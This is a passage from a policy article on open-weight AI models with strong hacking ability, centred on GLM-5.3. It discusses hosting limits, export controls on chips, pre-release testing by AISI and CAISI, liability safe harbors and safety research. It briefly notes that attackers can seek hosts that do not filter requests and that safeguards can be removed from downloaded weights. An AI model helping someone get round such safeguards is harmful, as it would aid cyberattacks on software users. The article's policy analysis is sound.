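GLM-5.3 is also fairly hard to run. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary gaming computer can hold in its graphics memory. Criminal groups and security firms can rent suitable machines. Amateur attackers and defenders are more likely to use a smaller model or a service that hosts the large one. A hosting company can still filter requests and close accounts, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

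### What governments could do

The companies most vocal about policy have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Nvidia sells processors used to run open models, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models with hacking capabilities close to the best available.

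Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case for restricting the most capable models, told the same outlet that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power. Closed models held the top eight places on one widely used ranking in October, which is some evidence for that concern. How much open models reduce the concentration is still a matter of judgement.

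The open models that AISI and CAISI singled out as the best at hacking in 2026 all came from Chinese companies. Neither an American ban on publishing weights nor an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 would have stopped any of them. Such a ban could also leave American defenders who want an open model dependent on Chinese ones.

The United States can affect what Chinese developers release mainly through export controls on chips. These controls target a stage of production where one country can cut off supplies that others can't easily replace. The US government has gone furthest with this approach. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to use advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule covers data centres abroad, which had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips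 without importing them.

The argument for the rule depends on a forecast that it will slow Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the harm if it hoped to change the rule. If the forecast is right, the gap between open and closed models could widen and give defenders more time. But the rule can't affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded, and it would also slow the development of models with no dangerous abilities.

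The evidence for testing before release is stronger, because the institutes have shown that they can measure a model's hacking ability within days or weeks. But they have often done so too late to affect the release decision. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after nearly three weeks. Only Kimi K3 was assessed before the planned release of its weights, and the assessment did not oblige Moonshot to wait.

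The voluntary American review scheme from June is a weak form of this proposal, and the EU's duties for the largest models go further. Neither has an agreed level of hacking ability above which a developer must keep the weights private. Setting one would be difficult because the same ability would be much less dangerous a year later if software makers had fixed the flaws it could find.

Another proposal is a US safe harbor that could protect developers of open models from liability for what other people do with their models, provided that the developers had taken agreed precautions. This would address the complaint that open developers made about California's SB 1047. Its value would depend on the precautions, and an obvious one is to test a copy of the model without its safeguards before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The proposal has not become law, and no one has measured whether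 such protection would lead to safer releases or only to more of them.

Public funding of safer open models would address the shortage of lasting safeguards. Governments already pay for some of this research, since AISI staff helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on leaving biological material out of training data. Hacking is harder to address this way, because a model that has never learned how attacks work would be little use for repairing software. More money might therefore not produce an open model that helps defenders and refuses attackers. AISI recommends combining partial measures in training, testing and access, and accepts that no current approach guarantees safety.

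China's developers have so far tried to combine openness with some control. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3 behind its own service for two weeks, let selected partners test it, and then released it to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted comparable models for longer and can tighten those restrictions again. The Chinese approach gives defenders everywhere a capable model at low cost, but Z.ai gave up most of its control on 28 August, a month before Anthropic published its tests of the safeguards.
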